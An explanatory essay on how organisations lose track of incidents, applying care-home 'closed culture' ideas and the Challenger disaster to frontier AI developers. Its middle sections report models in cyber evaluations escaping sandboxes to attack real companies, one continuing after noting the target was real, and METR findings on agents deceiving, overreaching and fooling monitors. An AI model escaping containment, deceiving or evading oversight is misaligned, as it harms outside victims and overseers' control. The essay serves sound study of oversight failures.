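# Closed organisational cultures and unreviewed incidents at AI developers

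## What a closed culture is and what it means to review an incident

A closed culture is an organisational culture in which poor practice goes unchallenged by staff or outsiders. The term comes from the regulation of health and social care in England, where inspectors apply it to hospitals and care homes in which mistreatment has become routine. Researchers have described related patterns in spaceflight and aviation. The idea is also relevant to companies that train powerful AI models, because their systems sometimes behave in ways nobody planned, and outsiders often learn of this only if the company discovers it and tells them. People in a closed culture may have stopped examining what they do without noticing, so the organisation need not be hiding anything.

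### The care regulator's term

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, defines a closed culture as "a poor culture that can lead to harm", including abuse and other breaches of human rights. This definition could fit almost any bad workplace and does not explain the word "closed". *Closed cultures in social care*, a Partners in Care and Health guide for the councils that buy care services, describes a setting that few outsiders enter, so that nearly everyone there day to day either uses the service or works for the provider. People in such a setting are less likely to notice, report or even consider a concern. The guide adds that a closed culture can also form in a service that does have visitors, as a sub-culture they never see. Applied to organisations in general, a closed culture is one in which neither insiders nor outsiders challenge the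 organisation's practices.

CQC took up the term in May 2019. On 21 May, CQC (2019) published early findings on hospital patients in long-term segregation and asked for better ways to identify "closed and punitive cultures of care". A day later it had to explain its own failure at Whorlton Hall, a hospital in County Durham for people with a learning disability and autistic people, where the BBC programme *Panorama* had filmed staff abusing patients. CQC inspectors had visited in March 2018 after a whistleblower's warning. They found 24-hour shifts and gaps in training and supervision, but the patients they spoke to said they felt safe, and health professionals from outside the hospital raised no concerns. In CQC's *Statement on Panorama* (2019), Paul Lelliott, its deputy chief inspector of hospitals, said the case showed how hard it is to see into "this type of 'closed culture'". The following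 year, CQC (2020) issued guidance on closed cultures and required all its inspectors to train on it.

The idea of a closed culture predates the term. In *Towards an explanation of the corruption of care*, Wardhaugh and Wilding (1993) found the words "isolated", "enclosed" and "inward-looking" recurring in inquiries into British long-stay hospitals. A 1971 inquiry had found that nobody applied any standards to Farleigh Hospital except its own. Wardhaugh and Wilding argue that an organisation cut off from its profession gets no new ideas and comes to expect little of itself beyond order and the absence of trouble. Once expectations are that low, little more has to change before abuse begins, and the change is hard to see. They offered this as a preliminary analysis to provoke discussion and illustrated it with cases, so it is a good hypothesis rather than a measured result.

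### Closing by intent and closing by drift

Closed cultures can develop deliberately or unintentionally, according to CQC's *Our work on closed cultures*. tri.x's *Reducing the Risk of a Closed Culture*, a chapter in the handbooks that some English councils give to adult-care staff, explains the difference. In an intentionally closed culture, poor practice is deliberate and runs through the whole service. An unintentionally closed culture usually develops slowly, as staff absorb poor practice and accept it without realising that it is poor.

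Deliberate concealment and slow drift can occur together. CQC's *COVID-19 Insight 12* drew on 29 inspections that had found evidence of closed cultures. In some of those services, managers had told staff not to report incidents, and inspectors suspected that a few notifications were late on purpose, but most of the poor reporting did not look intentional. When people have concealed something, an investigator can hope to find someone who knows the truth, but after a slow drift, even a manager who says that nothing is wrong may be answering honestly.

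The tri.x chapter lists four main features, and treats their presence as a sign that a closed culture probably exists:

1. Staff or managers no longer see the people they support as people.
2. Most of the people they support no longer speak up for themselves.
3. Near misses become more frequent and staff manage risk poorly.
4. Abuse, breaches of human rights and errors in care or treatment become more frequent, whether or not anyone intends them.

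The York and Blackburn with Darwen handbooks carry the same list, but it comes from a template published by tri.x, which cites no research for it. The agreement between the two councils is therefore not additional evidence for the list.

The items on near misses and on abuse and error concern incidents. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a care home resident swallows double her prescribed dose, that is an incident even if she feels no effect, because it broke the limit her doctor set. If the care worker spots the extra tablet in the cup and takes it back, that is a near miss. The item on poorly managed risk is broader because it also covers how staff work on days when nothing goes wrong. The remaining two items describe the relationship between staff and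 residents.

In the chapter, tri.x also counts it as suspicious when a service has recorded no accidents or incidents for some time. This is compatible with rising incidents, because in a closed culture incidents can increase while fewer are recorded.

### The five steps of incident review

Before an event can change how people work, somebody has to notice it, judge that it was abnormal, report it to a person with authority, investigate its causes and correct them.

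In an invented case, a care home resident takes 5 mg of a blood-thinning drug every evening. On Monday her doctor halves the dose and the pharmacy sends a box of weaker tablets, but the old box stays in the medicine trolley. On Wednesday the evening worker gives her 5 mg from the old box, twice her new dose.

On Thursday morning a colleague counts the tablets and notices that the old box has one too few and the new box one too many. She checks the chart, rules out a miscount and judges that something abnormal happened, namely that the resident had a double dose. She rings the doctor, fills in an incident form and takes it to the manager, who has the power to change the medicine round. The manager investigates why the old box was still there and finds that the doctor had telephoned the day shift, nobody had told the evening shift, and nobody was responsible for removing discontinued tablets.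 The manager gives that job to a named person on each shift and checks the trolley a month later to see whether it is being done.

The same double dose can disappear at any of the five steps.

| Step | How the error disappears | What the home has on file |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody counts the tablets until the end of the month, and by then the old box has gone. | Nothing |
| Judging it abnormal | The colleague finds the count wrong, but it is wrong most weeks, so she corrects the figure and moves on. | A tidy tablet count |
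| Reporting | She suspects a double dose. The last person who filled in a form spent an afternoon defending herself, so she mentions it over tea and goes no further. | Nothing |
| Investigating | The manager reads the form, reminds the evening worker to check the chart and closes the case that day. | A closed incident |
| Correcting | The manager finds the cause and writes that old stock must go back to the pharmacy, but gives nobody the job. | A closed incident with an action plan |

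In the first three cases, someone who knew the home only from its files would think it made few errors, and in the last two they would think it was diligent. In all five, the old box, or the next one like it, is still a hazard.

Because the steps come in sequence, moderate weakness at each one compounds. If each step works four times out of five, independently of the others, the home would correct only 0.8⁵ of its errors, or about a third. In practice, failures at different steps probably occur together. CQC listed under-reporting, managers unwilling to investigate and a failure to learn from incidents among the common features of its 29 services. But it chose those services because they showed signs of a closed culture, so the sample doesn't show how common this combination is elsewhere.

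The inspector general's office of the US health department followed real cases in much the same way. It started from harm to Medicare patients that its own reviewers had identified, and asked the hospitals what they had done about it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that half of the events never entered the hospitals' incident reporting or other surveillance systems. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the review covered 266 events and survey answers from 154 hospitals. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. So a large part of the loss came at the second step, when somebody could have seen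 the event but nobody thought it worth writing down. Losing incidents is common even among hospitals that were not chosen for having closed cultures, and a culture starts to close when nobody inside it knows that incidents are being lost.

Such judgements reflect an organisation's *safety culture*, the shared assumptions and habits that determine how it treats hazards in practice, whatever its written rules say. Every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, and a care home can have a faultless medicines policy and still ignore a wrong tablet count. Such judgements can also reflect *normalization of deviance*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people gradually coming to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster follows. The worker who corrects the figure because the count is always wrong is a small example.

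### Practices that never produce an incident

Incident review starts from an event, and a practice that runs the same way every day may never produce one. Old boxes could sit in the medicine trolley for a year before anyone picked up the wrong one. Until then there would be nothing to report, although the hazard was there every evening.

Wardhaugh and Wilding's main case is an extreme example, a regime called "pindown" that staff ran in children's homes in one English county. They confined children to a room, took away their clothes and treated schooling, books and company as privileges. In 1983 they used it on children who had run away or broken rules, and later on every child who entered certain homes. Staff recorded it in logbooks, and written versions of the rules existed. Managers knew and did not intervene, largely because the regime kept difficult children under control. It lasted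 six years, until a local councillor and a solicitor challenged it. By outside standards the regime was one long series of incidents, but Wardhaugh and Wilding describe a service so inward-looking that hardly anyone in it debated the practice. An incident form would have been of little use there, because the daily routine itself needed examining.

### What produces incidents at an AI developer

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of its everyday activities can produce incidents. The first is the training run, in which computers adjust a model's internal settings over weeks or months. In one common form of training, a program scores the model's attempts at tasks. The model may learn to raise its score in ways the developer didn't intend, such as by using network access it wasn't supposed to have.

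Evaluations can also cause incidents. Staff test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, in an isolated environment, or sandbox, that should have no connection to outside systems. If the isolation has a gap, a test attack can reach someone's real computer.

Developers also use their own models at work. An *agent* is an AI model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. Inside the company, agents may write software or run experiments with access to real systems, and they can delete data or go beyond the task. Some are internal-only models, which the company never releases to the public, so no customer can notice a fault.

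The five steps apply here with little change. Suppose an agent in a sandbox test contacts an outside address. A person or monitoring program has to notice the contact in a very large log. Someone has to decide that it was a breach rather than a quirk of the test, and tell a person who can stop the tests. That person has to find out why the route was open and get it closed. Routine practices can escape review here too. To save time, a team might give its agents broader permissions than they need, and continue for months without any event that prompts someone to question it.

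### How far the care-sector term carries over

CQC devised the term "closed culture" for places where people depend on staff for their basic needs and may be unable to leave or complain. Much of what it says about closed cultures applies only to those places. A software company has no residents whom staff could stop seeing as people, and its employees can resign. The people an AI developer's errors might hurt are mostly outside the company, which changes who could raise the alarm. Calling such a company closed therefore doesn't mean accusing it of cruelty or abuse.

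Only the account of unexamined practice carries over from care services to AI developers. It describes how practice drifts slowly without insiders noticing, the organisation judges itself by its own standards, and concerns never reach anyone who could act on them. Even in care, the account rests more on inquiries and inspectors' experience than on systematic research. CQC's *Closed Cultures summary narrative of progress* (2022) records that Professor Glynis Murphy, who reviewed CQC's regulation of Whorlton Hall, concluded that closed cultures were under-researched and that the factors which turn a poor culture into an abusive one needed much more study. The account can suggest where to look for lost incidents at AI developers, but evidence from the companies themselves is needed to show whether they lose any.

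## How incidents go unnoticed until someone looks back

An incident cannot be reviewed until somebody notices it. In a care home, an event that nobody sees may leave no trace beyond a wrong tablet count, but an AI developer usually has a detailed record, because the software that runs an agent saves a transcript of everything the model wrote, every command it gave and every reply it got. When a developer misses an incident, there is often a transcript of it that nobody has read. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that they had missed such incidents for months.

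On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident started the search and gave other developers something specific to look for in their own files.

### Three breaches that nobody had seen

On 23 July, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

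Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a made-up network. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access. In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real website, and over four runs Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the remaining exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

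Anthropic acted quickly once its review began. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, had identified the three incidents by the next day, sent notifications on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the intrusions themselves.

The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, but finding them took two days. The evidence existed and was not especially hard to find, so it is unclear why nobody had looked.

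### Unwatched tests and unread transcripts

The incidents went unnoticed partly because Anthropic monitored these tests less than it monitors ordinary use. Released Claude models come with monitoring and with classifiers, programs that screen for misuse. Anthropic ran the evaluations without them to measure what the underlying model could do, and it says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. Leaving them off is safe only if the test environment is sealed, but believing that it is sealed also makes monitoring seem pointless. Anthropic concedes that a test range full of fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and says that developers now need to hold such ranges to the same security standard as any other system their models run in.

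The transcripts went unread. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both it and its contractor could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This is quite a serious admission, because several passages in the transcripts would each have given a reader good reason to raise the alarm. In all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

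The research model's decision to stop did not alert anyone either. An employee who realised halfway through a security drill that they had broken into a stranger's office would presumably tell someone, but an agent may just end its run. Unless the developer has given it a way to report the problem and somebody reads the reports, the run is archived with all the others.

A reader would have needed to pay attention to notice, though, because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce transcripts of successful attacks, and line by line an attack on a real company looks much like an attack on an invented one. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures of AI systems look enough like ordinary operations for organisations to overlook them. It is a perspective article and contains no measurements, but these transcripts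 are a good example of what it describes.

The registry's own security software did catch one part of the incidents at the time, automatically removing the Mythos 5 package. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the removal led anyone to trace the package back to a Claude test. Outside parties can notice part of an incident without knowing which organisation it came from.

### The incident that the first search missed

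On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, before the other three, but the July review had missed it.

For that review, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic came across a further set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access while it was assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent review of the incidents.

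The company had therefore chosen which runs to search based on its own beliefs about which tests had a connection, and mistaken beliefs about this had allowed the incidents to happen. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), Anthropic also said that haste had limited its preliminary analysis and that it had been too ready to believe what Claude said.

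Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company found no cases beyond the four. Mynavi News reports only that it found no new case of equal or greater severity, which does not rule out less serious ones.

### A contractor that several developers shared

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in evaluations that involved Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of advanced AI systems. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that neither knew about it until the July review. It does not say who misunderstood what, but Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was offline, Irregular's environment was online, and evidently nobody compared the two.

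A developer that hires a specialist may assume that the specialist has checked the environment, and the specialist may assume that a client with its own security staff is monitoring what its model does there. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if both parties make them, nobody monitors the connection. The old tablets stayed in the care home's trolley for a similar reason.

Irregular also worked for other developers. In May, during one of Irregular's evaluations, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, after the Hugging Face incident had come to light. Google confirmed it publicly only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Google said that the model had stopped in all three cases, that Google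 had made sure the companies knew, and that it had seen no need for a public disclosure because the model had done no damage. The delay from May to July was a failure to notice, but from then until September Google knew about the incident and chose not to publish it.

Meta disclosed its own case in early August. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said the model had neither escaped from a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, is harsher, stating that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all evaded company controls. But the OECD labels that text as AI-generated, and it covers three companies in one sentence, so it is weak evidence against Meta's description.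 Press accounts link the case to Irregular but don't date the event. A spokesperson for Irregular said that the same problem had affected several developers and that the company had since fixed every known fault on its side. The spokesperson also said Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, which is probably how Meta found out.

| Case | Event | Discovery and trigger | Public disclosure |
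|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July, in a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August, while assembling transcripts for METR | 9 September |
| Meta | No date in press accounts | Probably late July, through Irregular | Early August |
| Google | May 2026 | End of July, through Irregular | 18 September, after a press report |

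After Anthropic's first post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta and Google have since made disclosures too, but the companies shared a contractor, which weakens the case for a pattern. If one supplier makes the same mistake for several clients, their breaches are closer to one piece of evidence about test security than to several. They are stronger evidence about whether developers notice incidents, because each client had its own chance to spot what its model was doing, and there is no sign that any of them did before late July.

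Incidents can come to light quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar behaviour in its own evaluations. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet by agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, beginning on 26 July, and says that AISI reportedly detected and contained them. AISI made them public on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That nine-day gap is much shorter than three months, but AISI had a slight advantage because OpenAI had made its disclosure five days before the first of these actions, which gave any tester fresh reason to be watching.

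Developers can notice incidents even faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an OpenAI model got around network restrictions during a training run on 20 September, and that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

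### More activity than people can read

Even a developer that watches every environment has to decide what people will read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

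This figure includes some episodes from testing akin to red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Misbehaviour in a test designed to provoke it is mostly just a test result. The figure also includes failed attempts, some of which would be near misses at most. The sources said most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. The figure is therefore more useful for estimating how much there is to review than for measuring damage, which it does poorly.

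Mills adds that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so that even a low rate of misbehaviour yields a large number of cases. An invented example gives a sense of the work. Suppose a developer carries out 300,000 runs, an automatic filter flags 1.5% of them, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each flagged run:

300,000 × 0.015 = 4,500 cases

4,500 × 0.5 hours = 2,250 hours

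In Anthropic's published test results, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in two evaluations. Both were adversarial tests in which the model could not solve the task any other way, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower.

At 40 hours a week, 2,250 hours is 56 weeks of work for one person, or less than six weeks for ten people. A large company could assign ten people. But if the 300,000 runs recur every quarter and the company has assigned only two reviewers, they have 1,040 hours in each 13-week quarter, less than half of what the flagged cases need. Either most cases wait and the backlog grows each quarter, or the reviewers spend about 14 minutes on each case instead of the 30 it needs, and the records still show that a person reviewed every case. Kasneci and Kasneci say that human review in general can be merely nominal if reviewers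 lack time, evidence or authority.

The other 295,500 runs are a harder problem because nobody reads them unless someone suspects the filter is wrong. Casual reading would help little. In Anthropic's July figures, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of the six. For an even chance, they would have had to read about 15,400, which would take 7,700 hours at half an hour each. Reading the whole set would take one person 35 years of full-time work.

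No developer can be expected to read everything its agents do, and reading more transcripts would probably not have caught these incidents. But the number of transcripts doesn't excuse the lack of a targeted search. An automated check for outside contact in tests that should have had none would not have required anyone to read 141,006 transcripts, and Anthropic needed only two days once it knew what to look for.

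OpenAI has had the same difficulty on a larger scale. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which relies on a Reuters report, says the company's review of the Hugging Face incident found further cases of agents breaching their intended containment during internal testing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying that it was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

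### What METR could see from inside

Two months before any of these disclosures, METR had examined how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

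METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find them and shut them down.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled as part of this work, lists 44 incidents so far in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 25 involved both deception and what METR calls overreach, where the agent knowingly went beyond its task. METR took 18 from its own evaluations of the companies' models, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's publications about its own models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.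 Because the list is a collection of examples, it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. It also can't be used to rank the companies, since Anthropic appears so often in large part because it publishes so much.

None of the agents on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes only in general terms how far companies apply it, and gives no figure for the share of internal activity they monitor. Their monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the quality varied, and the systems could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, managed this with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. METR says they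 would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had, so it thinks current models would find this very hard to do.

METR is open about the limits of its exercise. Companies could withdraw without an announcement and could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Most importantly here, it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. When METR published, Anthropic did not know that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in January and in April. Access to a company's people and files does not help an outside reviewer learn of an event that nobody in the company has noticed.

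### Neglected review or review at work

The late discovery of these incidents is fairly strong evidence that the companies had neglected review. In Anthropic's case, the evidence was already in transcripts, some of it in the model's own words, and a two-day search found three incidents. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. Anthropic itself says that more thorough review was possible.

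Defenders of the companies can answer that a neglectful company would not have searched at all. The affected organisations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. Instead it went through its files, halted its evaluations, notified the victims and published within eight days of starting. Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company later announced that its search had been faulty, and that it agreed to give METR broad access, including to employees.

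Each reading is right about a different period. Until 21 July the companies' routine checks did not detect any of these incidents, and afterwards Anthropic's retrospective review worked, with one significant miss. The difference between the two periods was a prompt from outside. Anthropic calls its review "proactive", which is fair in that no victim or regulator had complained, but it also says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The fourth incident surfaced because METR was due to receive files. Google learned of its case from a contractor that was reacting to the news about Hugging Face. In the published accounts, none of these incidents came to light through a scheduled check.

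That makes the evidence for neglect before July stronger than the evidence for healthy review after it, at least until a developer finds and reports a similar incident without another company's crisis prompting it. Ranking developers by how many incidents they have disclosed would still be a mistake. As in a care home, an empty record doesn't show that nothing went wrong, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose.

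## How repeated anomalies come to count as normal

People can see an abnormal event, record it accurately and still decide that it needs no action. If similar events keep happening and nothing terrible follows, they may stop thinking of them as abnormal. The care worker who corrected the tablet count because it was wrong most weeks had reached that point. Diane Vaughan developed the term "normalization of deviance" to explain a much larger case, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died.

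The physical cause was that the rubber-like O-rings sealing the joints in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters failed on an unusually cold morning, and hot gas burned through the booster wall. NASA, the US space agency, had known for years that gas was damaging O-rings on some flights, but kept flying the shuttle.

### From anomaly to baseline

Vaughan spent almost ten years reconstructing what NASA's engineers and managers decided about the boosters between 1977 and 1985. She drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes a sequence of decisions that repeated from launch to launch.

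The pattern began when engineers found after a shuttle flight that gas had eroded an O-ring. They treated the damage as a possible danger, but concluded from their analysis that the joint would still hold, so they classed the damage as an "acceptable risk" and set a numerical standard for it. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, adds that they were counting on a second ring to back up the first. When the next shuttle returned safely, the standard became a precedent, and engineers could compare new damage with it instead of with the performance they had originally expected. Over the years they accepted more and more erosion in this way.

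The accepted limit can rise without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers calculate a ring can lose 2 mm to erosion and still seal. After one flight a ring has lost 0.5 mm, and they accept that much because it leaves a fourfold margin. After a later flight the loss is 0.8 mm, which is over the limit, but they accept it because the ring could have lost two and a half times as much. Then they see 1.2 mm and accept that too. Each flight is only a little worse than the one before, but the margin has fallen from 4 to about 1.7, and nobody has found out why the rings erode.

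The pattern of damage made it harder to see the trend. Vaughan calls some signals mixed because, after engineers responded to damage with a fix, several undamaged flights followed and the fix seemed to have worked. She calls others weak because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became routine, and people took its regularity as a sign that they understood it.

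By this stage anyone who wanted to stop flying had to prove that flying was dangerous. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan that a redesign cost money and time, so its advocates had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, faced the same demand. They recommended against launching in the forecast cold, but they had no unambiguous data to support their warning, and NASA's managers reacted aggressively. Nobody had shown that the seals would work at that temperature either, yet the lack of data counted against the engineers. Thiokol's managers then made the decision without them, and the launch went ahead.

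Production pressure helps explain why NASA never stopped long enough to fix the joint. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing expensive hardware at sea. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. Vaughan also blames structural secrecy, which kept senior reviewers from seeing how serious the erosion was even though everyone knew about it.

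### Whether managers knowingly gambled

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident suggested instead that managers under heavy schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules to take a risk they had been warned about. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger makes the next seem safer.

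Vaughan picked the Challenger disaster because she believed it was an example of organisational misconduct, and she closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations. All three complied with NASA's rules. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every remaining flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of its outcome. The commission mistakenly thought the manager had ignored a ban on flying.

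Outsiders also misread the language of the documents. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' engineering charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. A NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining after all their safety work were acceptable. When the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using the official category for what would happen if the part failed. More than 700 other parts were in the same category, so his colleagues did not read the memo as an alarm.

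Her most important evidence that managers had not been gambling against their engineers' advice is in the files, which show that the two groups had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves prepared the earlier risk assessments. The commission missed some of this because, of the 15 working engineers who took part in that night's teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. NASA also often delayed launches, which would be odd if its managers were willing to sacrifice safety to the schedule.

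In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who regard what they are doing as normal and acceptable. Fear of losing his job may stop a manager who knows he is taking an undue risk, but it gives him no reason to change if he believes he is following a sound procedure.

Meiksins finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but thinks she infers too much from people following the rules. Someone can follow a procedure correctly while privately believing it will produce the wrong answer. He also points out that Vaughan knew less about what happened inside Thiokol than inside NASA. Thiokol's engineers recommended against a launch without hard data to support their recommendation, which was very unusual and suggests they may already have been more worried than their paperwork showed.

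In NASA's case, the shared assessments are good evidence against a knowing gamble, but they are weaker evidence about what people at Thiokol believed.

### Power and culture

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, had a different objection. In an afterword to a later edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argues that *Challenger* shows power at work rather than culture. The night before the launch fits his view well. The engineers said not to fly, their biggest customer disliked the answer, and their managers took the decision away from them. We hardly need a shared belief that the seals were safe to explain that night, because the people with authority could override the people without it.

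Silbey (2009) makes the complaint more general in *Taming Prometheus*, arguing that blaming disasters on culture hides the conflicting interests and unequal power inside organisations, and often leaves the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety. Boisjoly had a similar reaction to Vaughan's manuscript, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

Vaughan can answer that her account already includes power, mostly at higher levels. The White House and Congress cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, and NASA's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule. Engineers then came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of the job. Her account also better explains the years before the launch. The engineers accepted the earlier erosion without being overruled, because they had done the analysis themselves and agreed with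 it.

The two explanations may be closer than they look. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, criticise safety researchers for treating power mainly as something one person has and uses against another, when it also works through accepted procedures. For example, a rule that only hard data can stop a launch is part of the engineering culture, and everyone may sincerely believe in it, but it reliably favours whoever wants to launch. Perrow's objection is strongest for the final night, but we still need to explain how so many people had come to agree beforehand.

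### Columbia and the limits of NASA's reforms

In 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been coming off the tank for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the same size and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

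After *Challenger*, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, reviewed its list of critical parts, set up systems to track anomalies over time and brought astronauts into management. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives several reasons why these changes weren't enough. The 1986 commission had mostly blamed individual decisions and poor communication, so NASA mostly changed people and procedures. The commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, but NASA left each space centre with its own safety organisation, paid for by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. Each successful mission strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which seemed to justify the cuts.

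The foam problem developed much like the O-ring problem, with technical staff repeatedly accepting an anomaly that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. It is the best evidence that normalization of deviance at NASA was more than the fault of a few people in 1986, since most of them had left by the time of the *Columbia* accident. But *Columbia* fits Vaughan's picture of people faithfully following procedures less well, because the board that investigated it found that an informal chain of command had operated outside the organisation's rules.

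The board's agreement with Vaughan is also weaker support than it might seem, because she joined its staff as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. The interpretation of the history of foam strikes depends partly on her, though the history itself does not. She also warns that hindsight draws attention to the reforms that failed, while any accidents that other reforms prevented are invisible.

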